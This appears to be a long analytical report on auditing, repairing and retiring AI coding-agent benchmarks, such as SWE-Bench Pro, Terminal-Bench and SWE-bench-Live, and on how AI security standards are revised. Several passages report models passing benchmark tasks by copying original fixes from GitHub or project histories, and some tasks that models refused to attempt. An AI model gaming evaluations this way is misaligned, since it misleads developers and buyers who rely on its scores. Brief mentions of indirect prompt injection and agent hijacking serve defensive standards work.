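*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) is the most thorough outside check and covers both sets. It used two language models to read each task's description and tests and judge whether a competent programmer's correct fix could fail the tests. A task counted as too strict only if both models agreed. On 206 tasks whose status was already known, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

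The two models flagged 117 of Verified's 500 tasks (23%) and 258 of Pro's 731 (35%). OpenAI's count of 82 for Verified therefore looks low, as expected from an audit that covered only the hardest tasks. Both models flagged 85% of the Verified tasks that none of the top 30 agents solved, but only 5% of those that nearly all solved.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests on Verified and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests that check the fix, and 61% now passed. Counting all of these patches as correct would add 33 to 60 tasks to each of the top 30 agents' totals, or up to 12 percentage points. This is an upper limit because loosening a test can also let wrong patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

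Stricter tests in Dong, Zhan and Hu's study showed that Verified also passes some wrong patches. METR (2026) had the maintainers of the original projects review patches that had passed, and found that the maintainers would not have merged many of them. Maintainers also reject working code for its style, so not all of the rejected patches had been graded wrongly.

The first large outside audit of Pro came out in May 2026, before OpenAI's. Datacurve, a startup, ran ten models on 30 randomly chosen tasks and had a language model review the results, but no person checked its verdicts. According to VentureBeat, Pro's graders rejected correct work in 24% of cases and accepted bad work in 8.5%. These figures add up to the roughly one-third of runs that Datacurve said were marked wrongly, so they are probably shares of all runs. If so, Pro understated the average score by about 15 points. Datacurve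 was launching a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, at the time.

Scale AI's own repairs also support the critics. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the tasks, and that Scale AI repaired 391 and dropped 89. Together, these make up 66% of the set, but that figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 228 of the repairs dealt with the grading setup or the test environment, such as test runs that ran out of memory. The closest match to OpenAI's complaint is the 141 tasks whose tests required something the instructions had left out.

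### How a model could score 80% with 30% of the tasks broken

If broken tasks always rejected good work, no honest agent could have scored much above 70% on Pro. A score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks out of 731, so the best model must have passed some of the broken ones:

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Score for passing only the sound tasks | 72.6% | 65.9% |
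| Broken tasks the best model must have passed | At least 56 | At least 105 |
| Broken tasks whose main fault is a weak test | 30 | 69 |
| Score for passing the sound tasks and those 30 or 69 | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Passes still to explain | At least 26 | At least 36 |

Weak tests account for part of the gap. They count as broken because they let incomplete work pass, which makes a high score easier to reach.

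The rest must come from tasks with other faults, mostly strict tests or missing instructions. These tasks count as broken because a reasonable solution can fail, even if some solutions pass. If a test requires one of several sensible error messages, for example, an agent may happen to write that one. On Verified, the top 30 agents passed 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged as too strict, compared with 88% of the others. If a perfect agent also passed 31% of Pro's remaining broken tasks, the noise ceiling would be 83% or 84%, depending on the review. This estimate is rough because the 31% comes from a different benchmark, but it shows that the two findings are compatible.

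An agent can also pass a strict test by remembering the original fix or looking it up. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those 351. The 114 lost passes equal almost 16 percentage points on the 731 tasks.

An 80.3% score on Pro therefore includes lucky guesses, fixes the model remembered or copied, and incomplete work that passed, as well as legitimate solutions. It also excludes some correct work that was marked as failed. Nobody can work out a model's true score from the total alone.

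### Did OpenAI drop tests that its rivals were winning?

Some commentators suspected that OpenAI had a commercial motive for abandoning SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder saw a "possible strategic angle", since calling a benchmark contaminated casts doubt on rivals' scores. METR notes that Anthropic's models had led on Verified for most of its history.

The suspicion grew in July, when Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) reported complaints that OpenAI had turned against Pro just after xAI's Grok 4.5 overtook GPT-5.5 on it. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported that OpenAI also released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same week as the retraction.

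OpenAI did stand to gain. In a coding agent index run by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold scored 31 on Pro but between 64 and 84 on the other tests. When the firm replaced Pro with DeepSWE, the agent's overall score rose from 65 to 76, and it passed Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

But Artificial Analysis made that change in mid-June, about three weeks before OpenAI's retraction, because models were copying answers from the projects' histories. Datacurve had found such copying in more than 12% of the Pro runs it reviewed for two Claude models, and in none for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, so part of Claude's score on Pro was unearned. OpenAI had also helped create Verified, and its case against that test began with suspicious successes by its own model.

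But the faults probably don't fully explain the rivals' lead. On Scale AI's repaired version, with internet access blocked, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9%, and their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. These are newer models, so their scores don't show who deserved to lead in July.

The faults are well established, since Scale AI confirmed them and so did Aggarwal and Hu. OpenAI's motive for looking for them is harder to judge. A company that looks hardest for faults in the tests it is losing may still find real ones, but it may not examine the tests it is winning as closely. OpenAI could have answered some of the suspicion by publishing its verdict on each task, but as Ganhotra points out, it did not do so for either benchmark.

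### What developers and buyers had left

Suppose the retailer wanted a coding agent to fix bugs in its online shop, and in February it followed OpenAI's advice and asked every seller for a Pro score. In July, OpenAI no longer trusted those scores and named no replacement. Without a list of the broken tasks, neither the retailer nor the sellers could recalculate the scores using only the sound tasks. A large difference, such as 80% against 40%, was probably still informative, but a five-point difference was not, because copying alone could change a score by more than that.

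Some developers kept using Pro. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), an August paper on a model for scientific work, reports a Pro score from a test environment that the model's developers had altered to hide the answers in the projects' histories. By October, Scale AI had released the repaired version, V2, with 642 tasks. It can no longer separate the best models, which all score close to 100%, but it can separate cheaper ones. On a set of 51 harder tasks, the models' scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. The original fixes are still public, so models may still have memorised the answers to V2.

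DeepSWE has become one of the main replacements. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 tasks that Datacurve wrote from scratch and never added to the public projects, and its hand-written graders check what the program does rather than how the agent built it. This makes contamination and overly strict tests less likely. With so few tasks, however, a score of 75% from one run of each has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

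Developers also use Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Zhang and colleagues confirmed that 6 of the 66 tasks they audited accept a defective result. Cognition's newer benchmark, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), uses criteria written by experienced open-source maintainers for whether they would accept a patch. The highest score listed at its launch in October was 45.5%, for Claude Opus 5.5, so it can still measure better agents. But Cognition sells its own coding agent, Devin.

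Companies have also begun to advertise scores on private tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its "Expert-SWE (Internal)" test, but it gave no results for rival models and did not explain how it had checked the tasks. Private tasks are less likely to leak into training data, but Ganhotra objects that nobody outside the company can check the score.

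## Keeping a benchmark current

After outside auditors found faults in SWE-Bench Pro, Scale AI fixed the tasks and released them as a new version. Maintainers can also add new tasks on a schedule, keep the tasks secret, or retire the benchmark. These methods solve different problems, so a benchmark that lasts several years will probably need more than one.

### Correcting tasks and numbering the version

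In May, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1 of its command-line benchmark, which fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Nine tasks relied on outside software or services that had changed since version 2.0 was released. Another eight had limits on time or computing power that ruled out at least one valid method. In other tasks, the instructions didn't match the tests. One required a query in the language of PostgreSQL, a database system, but its tests checked for output from a different system.

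The fixes raised scores without any change to the agents. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold gained the most, about 12 percentage points. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared 19 agents on both versions and found their order almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. So a buyer could still use the faulty version to see which agents were better, but it was less reliable for estimating how often an agent would fail.

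Corrections take skilled labour and don't make a test harder. Snorkel AI's leaderboard page *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, now marked "Archived", shows that GPT-6 Astra had reached 87.4% on that version by September. Repairs against cheating, such as BenchJack's rounds of attack and repair, also don't make the tasks harder for an agent that doesn't cheat.

A version number can tell readers which scores they may compare, as long as it follows a rule. With version 4.0, Terminal-Bench adopted a rule from software publishing, where a version has three numbers. Applied to the refund test, it would work like this:

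| Number that goes up | What changed | What to do with old results | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (4.0.0 to 5.0.0) | Tasks, instructions, tools, or limits on time and computing | Run the agents again | The shop now accepts returns for 60 days |
| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | The grader | Mark the saved runs again | The grader now accepts "$54.04" as well as "54.04" |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation and other details that leave scores alone | Keep them | The firm corrects a typing error in the guide |

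Regrading saved runs is much cheaper than rerunning the agents, but it works only if the evaluator kept everything the grader needs. Under this rule, version 2.1 should have been called 3.0 because it changed instructions and resource limits.

Version 4.0 fixed 19 more tasks and removed eight. Two of those removed had become too easy, which Terminal-Bench defines as every model in the latest generation solving the task five times out of five. Models refused to attempt two others, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Removing the easy tasks saves computing time, though a retailer might keep them in a separate set for regression testing.

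### Adding fresh tasks on a schedule

A corrected task may still be in a model's training data. A new one can't be, if the developer finished training the model before anyone wrote the task. Coding tests are the easiest to renew this way, because programmers report and fix bugs every day. At Microsoft, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, automated the work:

1. A program searches popular Python projects for bug reports that have both a fix and tests.
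2. An agent called RepoLaunch reads the project's setup instructions, installs the software as it stood before the fix, and tries to get the existing tests to run.
3. The program runs the tests before and after the original fix, several times over. It keeps the task only if the results are consistent and at least one test goes from failing to passing.

The first release of the SWE-bench-Live benchmark had 1,319 tasks from 93 projects. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues note that 68 expert annotators took about a year to produce a similar benchmark's 1,632 tasks by hand.

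Regularly adding tasks to a benchmark protects its scores from contamination only if evaluators use the newest tasks. In September 2025, SWE-bench-Live settled on adding 50 tasks a month. When its maintainers posted results for Claude 4.5 that December, they still warned that the answers might have been in the model's training data, which ran to July 2025.

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pipeline at Nebius, a cloud computing company. Its leaderboard compares the date of each task with the release date of each model, and highlights a result in red if it includes any task older than the model. Readers can choose the period that the tasks come from. Nebius runs every model itself, five times, with the same simple scaffold and prompts, so developers can't submit only their best run.

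Scores from small monthly batches are noisy. If an agent passes 80% of 50 tasks, its score has a margin of error of about 11 points. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, Nebius has moved to larger, less frequent batches, such as one of 110 tasks covering March, April and part of May 2026. That reduces the margin to between 7 and 8 points, but buyers wait longer for a score on fresh tasks.

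The greater drawback is lower quality, because nobody reviews each task by hand. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model on human reviews of SWE-bench tasks and had it predict the reviewers' verdicts on 413 others. It matched the reviewers 67% of the time on whether a task's tests were fair, compared with 56% for always giving the more common verdict. On whether the description was clear, it matched them 79% of the time, which was no better than always giving the more common verdict. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of their own tasks may be impossible to solve from the description alone.

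This makes low scores on fresh tasks hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands scaffold solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified but 19.25% of the fresh tasks in SWE-bench-Live, and they suspect that agents have overfitted to the older test. But people had screened the Verified tasks for clear descriptions and fair tests, and nobody had screened the new ones, which probably explains some of the gap.

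A comparison within SWE-bench-Live avoids that problem. The agent solved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from projects that SWE-bench also uses and 18.89% of the rest. This gap of about 4 points has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it could be due to chance. But the SWE-bench projects were larger, and agents generally do worse on large projects, so the gap may understate how much familiarity with a project helps.

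No public source regularly supplies new refund disputes with agreed answers, so the testing firm would have to write new tasks or buy them. The retailer can use its own requests from last month, although someone would have to check that the clerks decided them correctly.

### Keeping the tasks secret

A test can stay in use longer if it is kept secret, because its answers don't reach training data. But developers can't run a secret test themselves, so someone they trust has to run it for them. NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) offers this service. NIST (2026) published its road map on 24 July and described itself as a neutral third party.

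Organisations can take part in two ways. A data provider gives NIST a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and learns how well leading models perform. A model provider submits a model that works with NIST's software interface. NIST queues the models in order of arrival, runs them on the hidden data in a closed environment and scores them all with the same measures.

NIST posts the result for every submitted system with the name of the organisation behind it, according to its *AITE Overview*, so a developer can't enter several models and reveal only the best. NIST also promises in its *FAQs* to protect both data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material.

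AITE did not begin with agents. Its first three tests are for vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text. The model looks at a picture or a few video frames and gives one answer:

| Test | What the model decides | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons | Whether an image shows two dots, one or none | 641 | Squared error of the model's probabilities |
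| Human genome | Whether software identified a set of genetic variants correctly | 10,000 | Average of two error rates |
| Public safety | Whether video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Weighted cost of missed events and false alarms |

In mid-August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only one example model, whose average error rate on the genome test was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. NIST warns that results on so few tasks may not carry over to new data. It hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually but has given no date for testing agents.

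Blind tests of agents would be harder to arrange. If an agent's model runs on its developer's servers, the secret tasks pass through those servers. If the tester runs the model instead, the developer has to give the tester its most valuable product. Agents also need tools and sometimes internet access, and secret material could leak through either.

Secret tasks may also come from public material. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* has 50 held-out tasks in which an agent can run a program but not read its code, and must write new code that behaves the same way. Vetto, a company that makes such tasks, concedes that models may have seen some of the original programs in training, but argues that a model that has seen the code may still be unable to reconstruct it from the program's behaviour.

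The case for blind testing is compatible with Akhtar and colleagues' finding that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, because secrecy protects against leaks but doesn't keep a test hard as agents improve. Suppose two agents can each do 70% of the refund tasks, and one has also memorised the answers to another 20%. They score 90% and 70% on a public test, but both score 70% on a secret one, which correctly reflects their ability. A year later, their successors can each do 97% of the tasks without memorised answers, and even the secret test can no longer rank them.

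Akhtar and colleagues add that developers can prepare for a well-known secret test without seeing any of its tasks, because they learn what kind of work it contains. That preparation may make the agent better at the work itself, or only at tasks in the test's format.

### Comparing scores from different versions

Suppose the testing firm updates its refund test. It drops 100 easy tasks, keeps 400 and adds 100 harder ones. Agent A took the old version, and the firm now runs it on the new tasks too. Agent B is newer and takes only the new version.

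| Tasks | Agent A passes | Agent B passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dropped tasks | 100 | Not tested |
| 400 tasks in both versions | 300 | 316 |
| 100 new tasks | 50 | 54 |
| **Score on version 1** | **80%** | **Not tested** |
| **Score on version 2** | **70%** | **74%** |

Agent A's score falls by 10 points although nobody has changed the agent. If its seller keeps advertising 80% while the rival truthfully advertises 74%, a buyer who ignores the version numbers will probably choose the wrong agent.

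The most reliable remedy is to run the old agents on the new version, as in the last row. This can be expensive, because companies usually charge for a model by the token, which is a fragment of text. A full run on Terminal-Bench 4.0 used 6.5 billion tokens with Claude Opus 5 and 21.6 billion with Claude Sonnet 5. Rerunning can also be impossible, because companies withdraw old models. But the firm may not need to rerun every old agent, since Dong, Zhan and Hu linked two halves of a coding benchmark quite accurately by rerunning just three.

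The firm can avoid running Agent A again by comparing the agents on the tasks that both versions share, called *anchor tasks*. Agent A passed 75% of the 400 shared tasks and Agent B passed 79%. With only the two totals, the 4-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the firm should compare the agents task by task. The anchors have to stay exactly the same, including their grader and environment. They are the oldest tasks in the test, so if they are public, the newer agent has had more chance to learn the answers.

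The firm can also put both versions on a common scale. In the statistical model that NIST tried on language models, the natural logarithm of the odds of success equals an agent's ability minus a task's difficulty. Treating each version as one large task gives a rough conversion:

1. Set the difficulty of version 1 to 0. Agent A's 80% then means an ability of ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39.
2. The same agent scored 70% on version 2, and ln(0.7 / 0.3) is 0.85. The difficulty of version 2 is therefore 1.39 − 0.85, or 0.54.
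3. Agent B's 74% on version 2 means an ability of ln(0.74 / 0.26) + 0.54, or 1.59.
4. An agent with that ability would be expected to score about 83% on version 1.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, applies much the same idea to many benchmarks at once. It uses overlapping results to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. This can place new and old models on the same scale even if they have no test in common, as long as results from other models link their tests.

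Such a scale assumes that one number can describe what a model can do. A model that is excellent at mathematics but mediocre with customers may get the same index as one with the opposite strengths, so the index would be a poor guide for the retailer. Leaked answers and faulty tasks in the underlying benchmarks also affect the index.

### Freezing the environment or refreshing it

Evaluators freeze a test environment so that others can repeat the test later and get the same result, but the environment gradually becomes outdated. A coding task built on 2024 software tests how well an agent works with versions that fewer companies use each year. A mock shop is also outdated if real shops have moved to new payment tools.

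It is also hard to freeze a benchmark completely. Terminal-Bench 2.0 included a fixed copy of the software for every task, but agents had internet access, and the nine tasks that depended on outside software or services still changed.

SWE-bench-Live freezes each task but keeps adding new ones. While RepoLaunch sets up a task, the package installer can find only software versions that existed at the time of the original code, a restriction that Zhang and colleagues call a "time machine". The maintainers also keep two subsets of the benchmark fixed, so people can compare agents at a predictable cost while the full set grows.

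Test procedures also become outdated. In February 2026, SWE-rebench removed its limit of 80 steps per task because newer models no longer got stuck in endless loops and the limit only held them back. It also dropped the worked examples from its prompts. In the same month, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold it uses for SWE-bench Verified (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*).

Changing how agents are run can affect a benchmark score more than adding new tasks does. When Buchanan and colleagues moved OpenAI models from OpenAI's own Codex scaffold to Terminus 2, accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell by up to 29.9 points. Allowing more time for each task closed the gap, so the drop was mainly due to Terminus 2 being slower. Terminal-Bench 4.0 now gives agents eight hours for every task, and leading models rarely or never run out of time. Its scores therefore depend less on speed, so a buyer who cares about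 speed needs separate figures for it.

An annual edition would be a sensible compromise for the refund test. The firm would freeze the shop, tools and limits for a year, then run a few agents on both the old and new editions before retiring the old one.

### Who does the upkeep and who pays

People with a stake in the results do much of the upkeep of agent benchmarks. Z.AI, a Chinese model developer, helped fix 11 of the 28 tasks that changed in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Grants from the Laude Institute and four companies support the leaderboard runs for version 4.0. The companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.AI and SpaceX AI, all develop models that could appear on the leaderboard.

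A company that proposes fixes to a benchmark its own agent is scored on can bias the benchmark even if every fix is correct. When it studies its agent's failures, it finds the tests that wrongly reject good work, because those lower its score. It has little reason to look for tests that wrongly pass its agent. Together, its fixes will therefore tend to raise scores, especially the company's own. Terminal-Bench reduces this risk by reviewing reported faults in public and keeping a list of changes for every task. A reviewer with no model on the leaderboard could reduce it further by looking for tests that wrongly pass agents.

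Funders can also influence a benchmark through its running costs. A project that depends on developers' grants may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses them, though nothing suggests that Terminal-Bench has done so. When nobody pays for regular runs, a leaderboard falls behind and readers must rely on developers' own figures. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, noted that the SWE-bench team seldom updated its official leaderboard, and welcomed its full run of current models because the scores did not come from the laboratories themselves. Four days later, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified.

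Companies that sell evaluation services, such as Scale AI and Datacurve, have a different interest because faults in a rival benchmark help their business. Public funding avoids most of these conflicts, but it has limits. NIST, for example, will accept only a very small number of outside tests and models in the first phase of AITE.

Some researchers who study benchmarks are not independent either. Akhtar and colleagues disclose that some members of their coalition, including co-authors, had contributed to models or evaluations in the study. The team applied the same procedure to every benchmark, and its data and code are public, so others can check the results.

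### Ganhotra's audit trail

Ganhotra proposed a simple rule in November 2026: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". A score would always come with a record of:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- any requirements that the tests assume but the instructions leave out
- what the maintainers did to limit leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark

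The second score may be the most useful item for a buyer. Suppose two refund agents both pass 400 of 500 tasks, and a review finds that 50 of the tasks have unstated requirements:

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| 450 sound tasks | 385 passes (86%) | 370 passes (82%) |
| 50 faulty tasks | 15 passes | 30 passes |
| All 500 tasks | 80% | 80% |

The agents tied on the whole benchmark, but Agent C did better on the sound tasks. Agent D's 30 passes on the faulty tasks are also a reason to check whether it had seen the answers, since the instructions didn't specify what the tests for those tasks required.

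Developers already disclose part of this. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI put a note about memorisation beside GPT-5.5's score on SWE-Bench Pro. Anthropic said in a footnote for Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks had flagged some tasks as possibly memorised. He objects that both companies still reported the headline scores. He wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks.

One drawback of the proposal is that developers can train agents to meet a test's unstated requirements if maintainers publish them while the test is still in use. For a secret benchmark, an outside auditor could read the full record and publish only a summary and the second score. A record can also have too little detail. "Two engineers reviewed every task" may describe a week's work or an afternoon's, so the record should give the hours spent and the verdict on each task.

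No one is currently required to follow the rule. Ganhotra cites a survey in which 100 corporate technology chiefs said they routinely consider benchmark scores when choosing a model. If buyers like these refused to consider a score without its trail, sellers would have a strong reason to supply the trail.

### When to retire a benchmark

When a benchmark misleads people and its maintainers can't reasonably repair it, they should retire it. Retirement ends a long record of comparable scores and may leave buyers without a replacement. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) explains why it often happens late. Developers have little reason to abandon a test that makes their models look good, and a benchmark's creators want to protect their earlier work and reputation.

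A benchmark may stay in use after one organisation drops it. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, but evaluators kept running it, and by September the best score was 97%, according to *SLR-Eval* (2026). Epoch AI still has a page for the benchmark but labels it "Flawed" and uses only the 484 tasks that work on its systems.

San Joaquin and colleagues list seven reasons to retire a benchmark: saturation, contamination, unbalanced data, a high rate of wrong answers, a task that no longer matters, assumptions that no longer hold, and labels whose meaning has changed. They deliberately set no thresholds. They recommend partial retirement where maintainers can remove or correct the bad tasks. If the task no longer matters or its assumptions no longer hold, they would usually retire the whole benchmark.

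Akhtar and colleagues advise designers to write the procedure for retirement before launch, when nobody yet has a score to defend. The testing firm could adopt rules like these, with thresholds suited to a test of 500 tasks:

| Warning sign | How to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The leaders are tied near the highest achievable score | Task-by-task comparisons can't separate the top five in two successive rounds | Stop ranking agents, but keep the test as a minimum requirement |
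| The leaders are tied well below that score | The same comparisons, plus a review of the tasks that all five fail | Repair any faulty tasks and wait for better agents |
| Many tasks are faulty | An audit of a random sample finds more than 5% | Publish the list, repair the tasks and issue a new version |
| Answers have leaked | Agents do clearly better on old tasks than on new ones of similar difficulty | Replace the leaked tasks, or retire the test if most have leaked |
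| The job has changed | Retailers now give agents work that the test leaves out | Retire the test |
| Nobody maintains it | Fault reports go unanswered for six months | Mark it as archived |

The 5% figure is a matter of judgement. It would mean about 25 faulty tasks, enough to reverse many of the small gaps between leading agents. A test that only has to distinguish good agents from bad ones could still work with more faulty tasks.

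Tracking the share of tasks that at least one agent has solved also helps. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* uses this "any agent" figure as a sign of saturation. If the figure is 98% and the best single agent scores 85%, agents still have room to improve. If both are 85%, no agent has solved the remaining 15% of tasks, and the maintainers should check whether those tasks can be solved.

If a benchmark's maintainers have disappeared or refuse to act, someone else may need to retire it. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that a public body such as the European Union's AI Office could publish a list of retired benchmarks, give its reasons for each, and let the creators appeal.

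The paper also lists what a retirement notice should contain, including the version affected, the evidence, the timetable, an alternative, and advice on how to read old scores. Its sample notice, for a fictional retirement of the original SWE-bench, directs users to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified seven months after the paper came out, so a notice should also include a date for rechecking the alternative.

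## Keeping a standard current

A few engineers can correct a faulty benchmark task in an afternoon. Changing a standard takes longer, because people with different interests have to agree on the wording, and companies may already hold contracts and certificates based on the old text. Agents keep improving in the meantime. On the Remote Labor Index, the test built from freelance projects, the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, less than half the time the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) allows for writing one standard.

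### How long each document takes to change

An international AI standard comes from a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. It normally passes through six stages:

1. **Proposal.** The committee's members vote on whether to start the work.
2. **Drafting.** A working group of experts writes a first text.
3. **Committee.** The members comment on the draft until they broadly agree.
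4. **Enquiry.** All national bodies get 12 weeks to comment and vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. **Approval.** If the comments led to technical changes, the national bodies hold a final eight-week vote.
6. **Publication.** ISO and the IEC release the standard.

Developing an ISO standard can take three years. The national bodies then review it at least every five years and confirm, revise or withdraw it. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, came out in December 2023, so its first review is due by the end of 2028. A review does not have to produce a new edition. ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent standard for information security, dates from 2005 and had new editions only in 2013 and 2022.

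NIST can move faster because it doesn't need a vote among countries. It usually publishes a draft, takes comments for a month or more, and then issues a final text. It may also publish extra drafts. NIST first released its *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) as a "preliminary draft" and asked readers about its structure and topics. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) page sought comments on a second public draft about the misuse of AI models.

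One revision can also make another necessary. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the report of a May meeting with more than 400 participants. The report, published in November, lists as future work an update of SP 800-61, NIST's guideline on responding to security incidents. NIST had revised that guideline in April 2025, for the first time since 2012. The October practices for agent incidents from NIST, NSA and CISA draw on the 2025 revision, so the agencies may have to update the practices too.

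Consortia and companies update their standards more often. OWASP, a security foundation, published its first list of risks for language-model applications in August 2023 and the next full revision in November 2024. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that works on insurance for agents, revises its AIUC-1 standard for agents every quarter. The maintainers of MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools, issued four dated versions between November 2024 and November 2025.

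The time horizon that METR measures, the length of task a model can complete half the time, gives a rough idea of what these intervals mean. METR estimated in 2025 that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Over m months, that is growth by a factor of 2^(m/7):

| Document | Interval | Growth in task length over that interval |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC standard, from one review to the next | 60 months | 380 times |
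| ISO/IEC standard, from proposal to publication | 36 months | 35 times |
| OWASP's list for language-model applications | 15 months | 4.4 times |
| MCP, average between versions | 4 months | 1.5 times |
| AIUC-1 | 3 months | 1.3 times |

METR has since measured faster growth, so these factors are probably too low. Longer tasks make only some rules obsolete. A rule that a person must approve every step soon becomes unworkable, but "Give each agent its own identity" is good advice whether the agent works for an hour or a week.

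### Seven years of NIST's attack taxonomy

NIST has been classifying attacks on AI systems since 2019. Its taxonomy covers *adversarial machine learning*, the study of deliberate attacks such as corrupting the data a model learns from. The taxonomy is a voluntary guideline that defines terms for people who write standards. With shared terms, "indirect prompt injection" can mean the same thing in a retailer's contract as in a seller's security report.

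| Date | What NIST published | Time since the previous text | Coverage of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | First draft | | Predates agents built on language models |
| March 2023 | A new draft that replaced it | 3 years 4 months | |
| January 2024 | Final text of the 2023 edition | 10 months | No section |
| March 2025 | 2025 edition | Over 14 months | Two paragraphs |
| November 2026 | Draft of the 2026 edition | Over 19 months | Main focus |

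The first attempt, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), sorted the field into attacks, defences and consequences. Comments closed in January 2020, and NIST replaced the draft three years later without finalising it.

NIST (2023) kept the replacement draft open for comment for nearly seven months because it wanted outsiders to help keep the taxonomy up to date. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) was the first final text, published more than four years after the first draft. It separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, and covers prompt injection against language models connected to company documents.

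The next edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gave attacks identification numbers. Indirect prompt injection, for example, became NISTAML.015, so other documents can refer to it without relying on a page number. The edition also added a short section on agents, which explained that an attacker could hijack an agent to run code or steal data, and described security research on agents as "still in its early stages".

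The 2025 edition was still current in January 2026, when NIST asked the public about agent security and listed it as a resource in the Federal Register (2026). Its two paragraphs on agents were by then little help to anyone answering NIST's questions. But its roughly four pages on the more general category of indirect prompt injection were still relevant, since respondents broadly agreed that this was the leading threat to agents.

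NIST had planned to update the taxonomy every year, but 19 months passed before the next draft. In between, NIST made small corrections that did not change the advice. The publication page for Vassilev and colleagues' report lists a corrected file from April 2025, with updated author affiliations and better image descriptions. In June, NIST noted an error on a page of the attack index and left the correction for a future revision.

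The 9 November 2026 draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on attacks against agents and how to limit them. It has a separate index of these attacks alongside the general one (NIST, 2026). Comments were due by 18 December, which gave readers 39 days, compared with nearly seven months in 2023. NIST finalised the 2023 edition about three months after comments closed. If it takes as long this time, the new edition will appear in late March 2027, two years after the last one.

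NIST also moved the taxonomy from its AI 100-2 series to a new number, SP 2400-102, so a contract that cites "NIST AI 100-2" now refers to the old series. The draft uses "SI" instead of "AI", as federal documents now must, so a company searching for new guidance on "AI agents" could miss it.

### The draft on measuring uplift

On 24 November 2026, NIST proposed a guideline on *uplift*, the difference that AI makes to how well people perform a task. The 90-day comment period on the draft, SP 2400-801, closes on 22 February 2027. The draft extends NIST's work on testing beyond what a benchmark alone can measure. For example, a refund agent's benchmark score measures how often it succeeds alone, but a retailer may want to know whether clerks make better decisions when the agent advises them.

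The usual way to measure the uplift from an agent is a randomised controlled trial. Suppose the retailer has 60 clerks and chooses 30 at random to use the agent. Over a month, those 30 decide 90% of disputed refunds correctly, while the other 30 decide 80% correctly. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points. If the retailer had asked for volunteers instead, the best clerks might have come forward, and some of the 10 points would reflect their skill. Since each clerk decides many refunds, the margin of error depends on the number of clerks as well as the number of refunds.

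Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) had already proposed rules for such trials in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. Their framework starts with four kinds of validity from the social sciences, which can be put as questions about the retailer's trial:

- Is the 10-point difference too large to be chance?
- Did the agent cause it?
- Does "decided correctly" measure what the retailer cares about?
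- Would the result hold in other shops?

A fifth principle is that researchers should be open about their methods and let others repeat and verify the work. The paper turns the five principles into 33 guidelines, each with a reason, instructions and supporting evidence.

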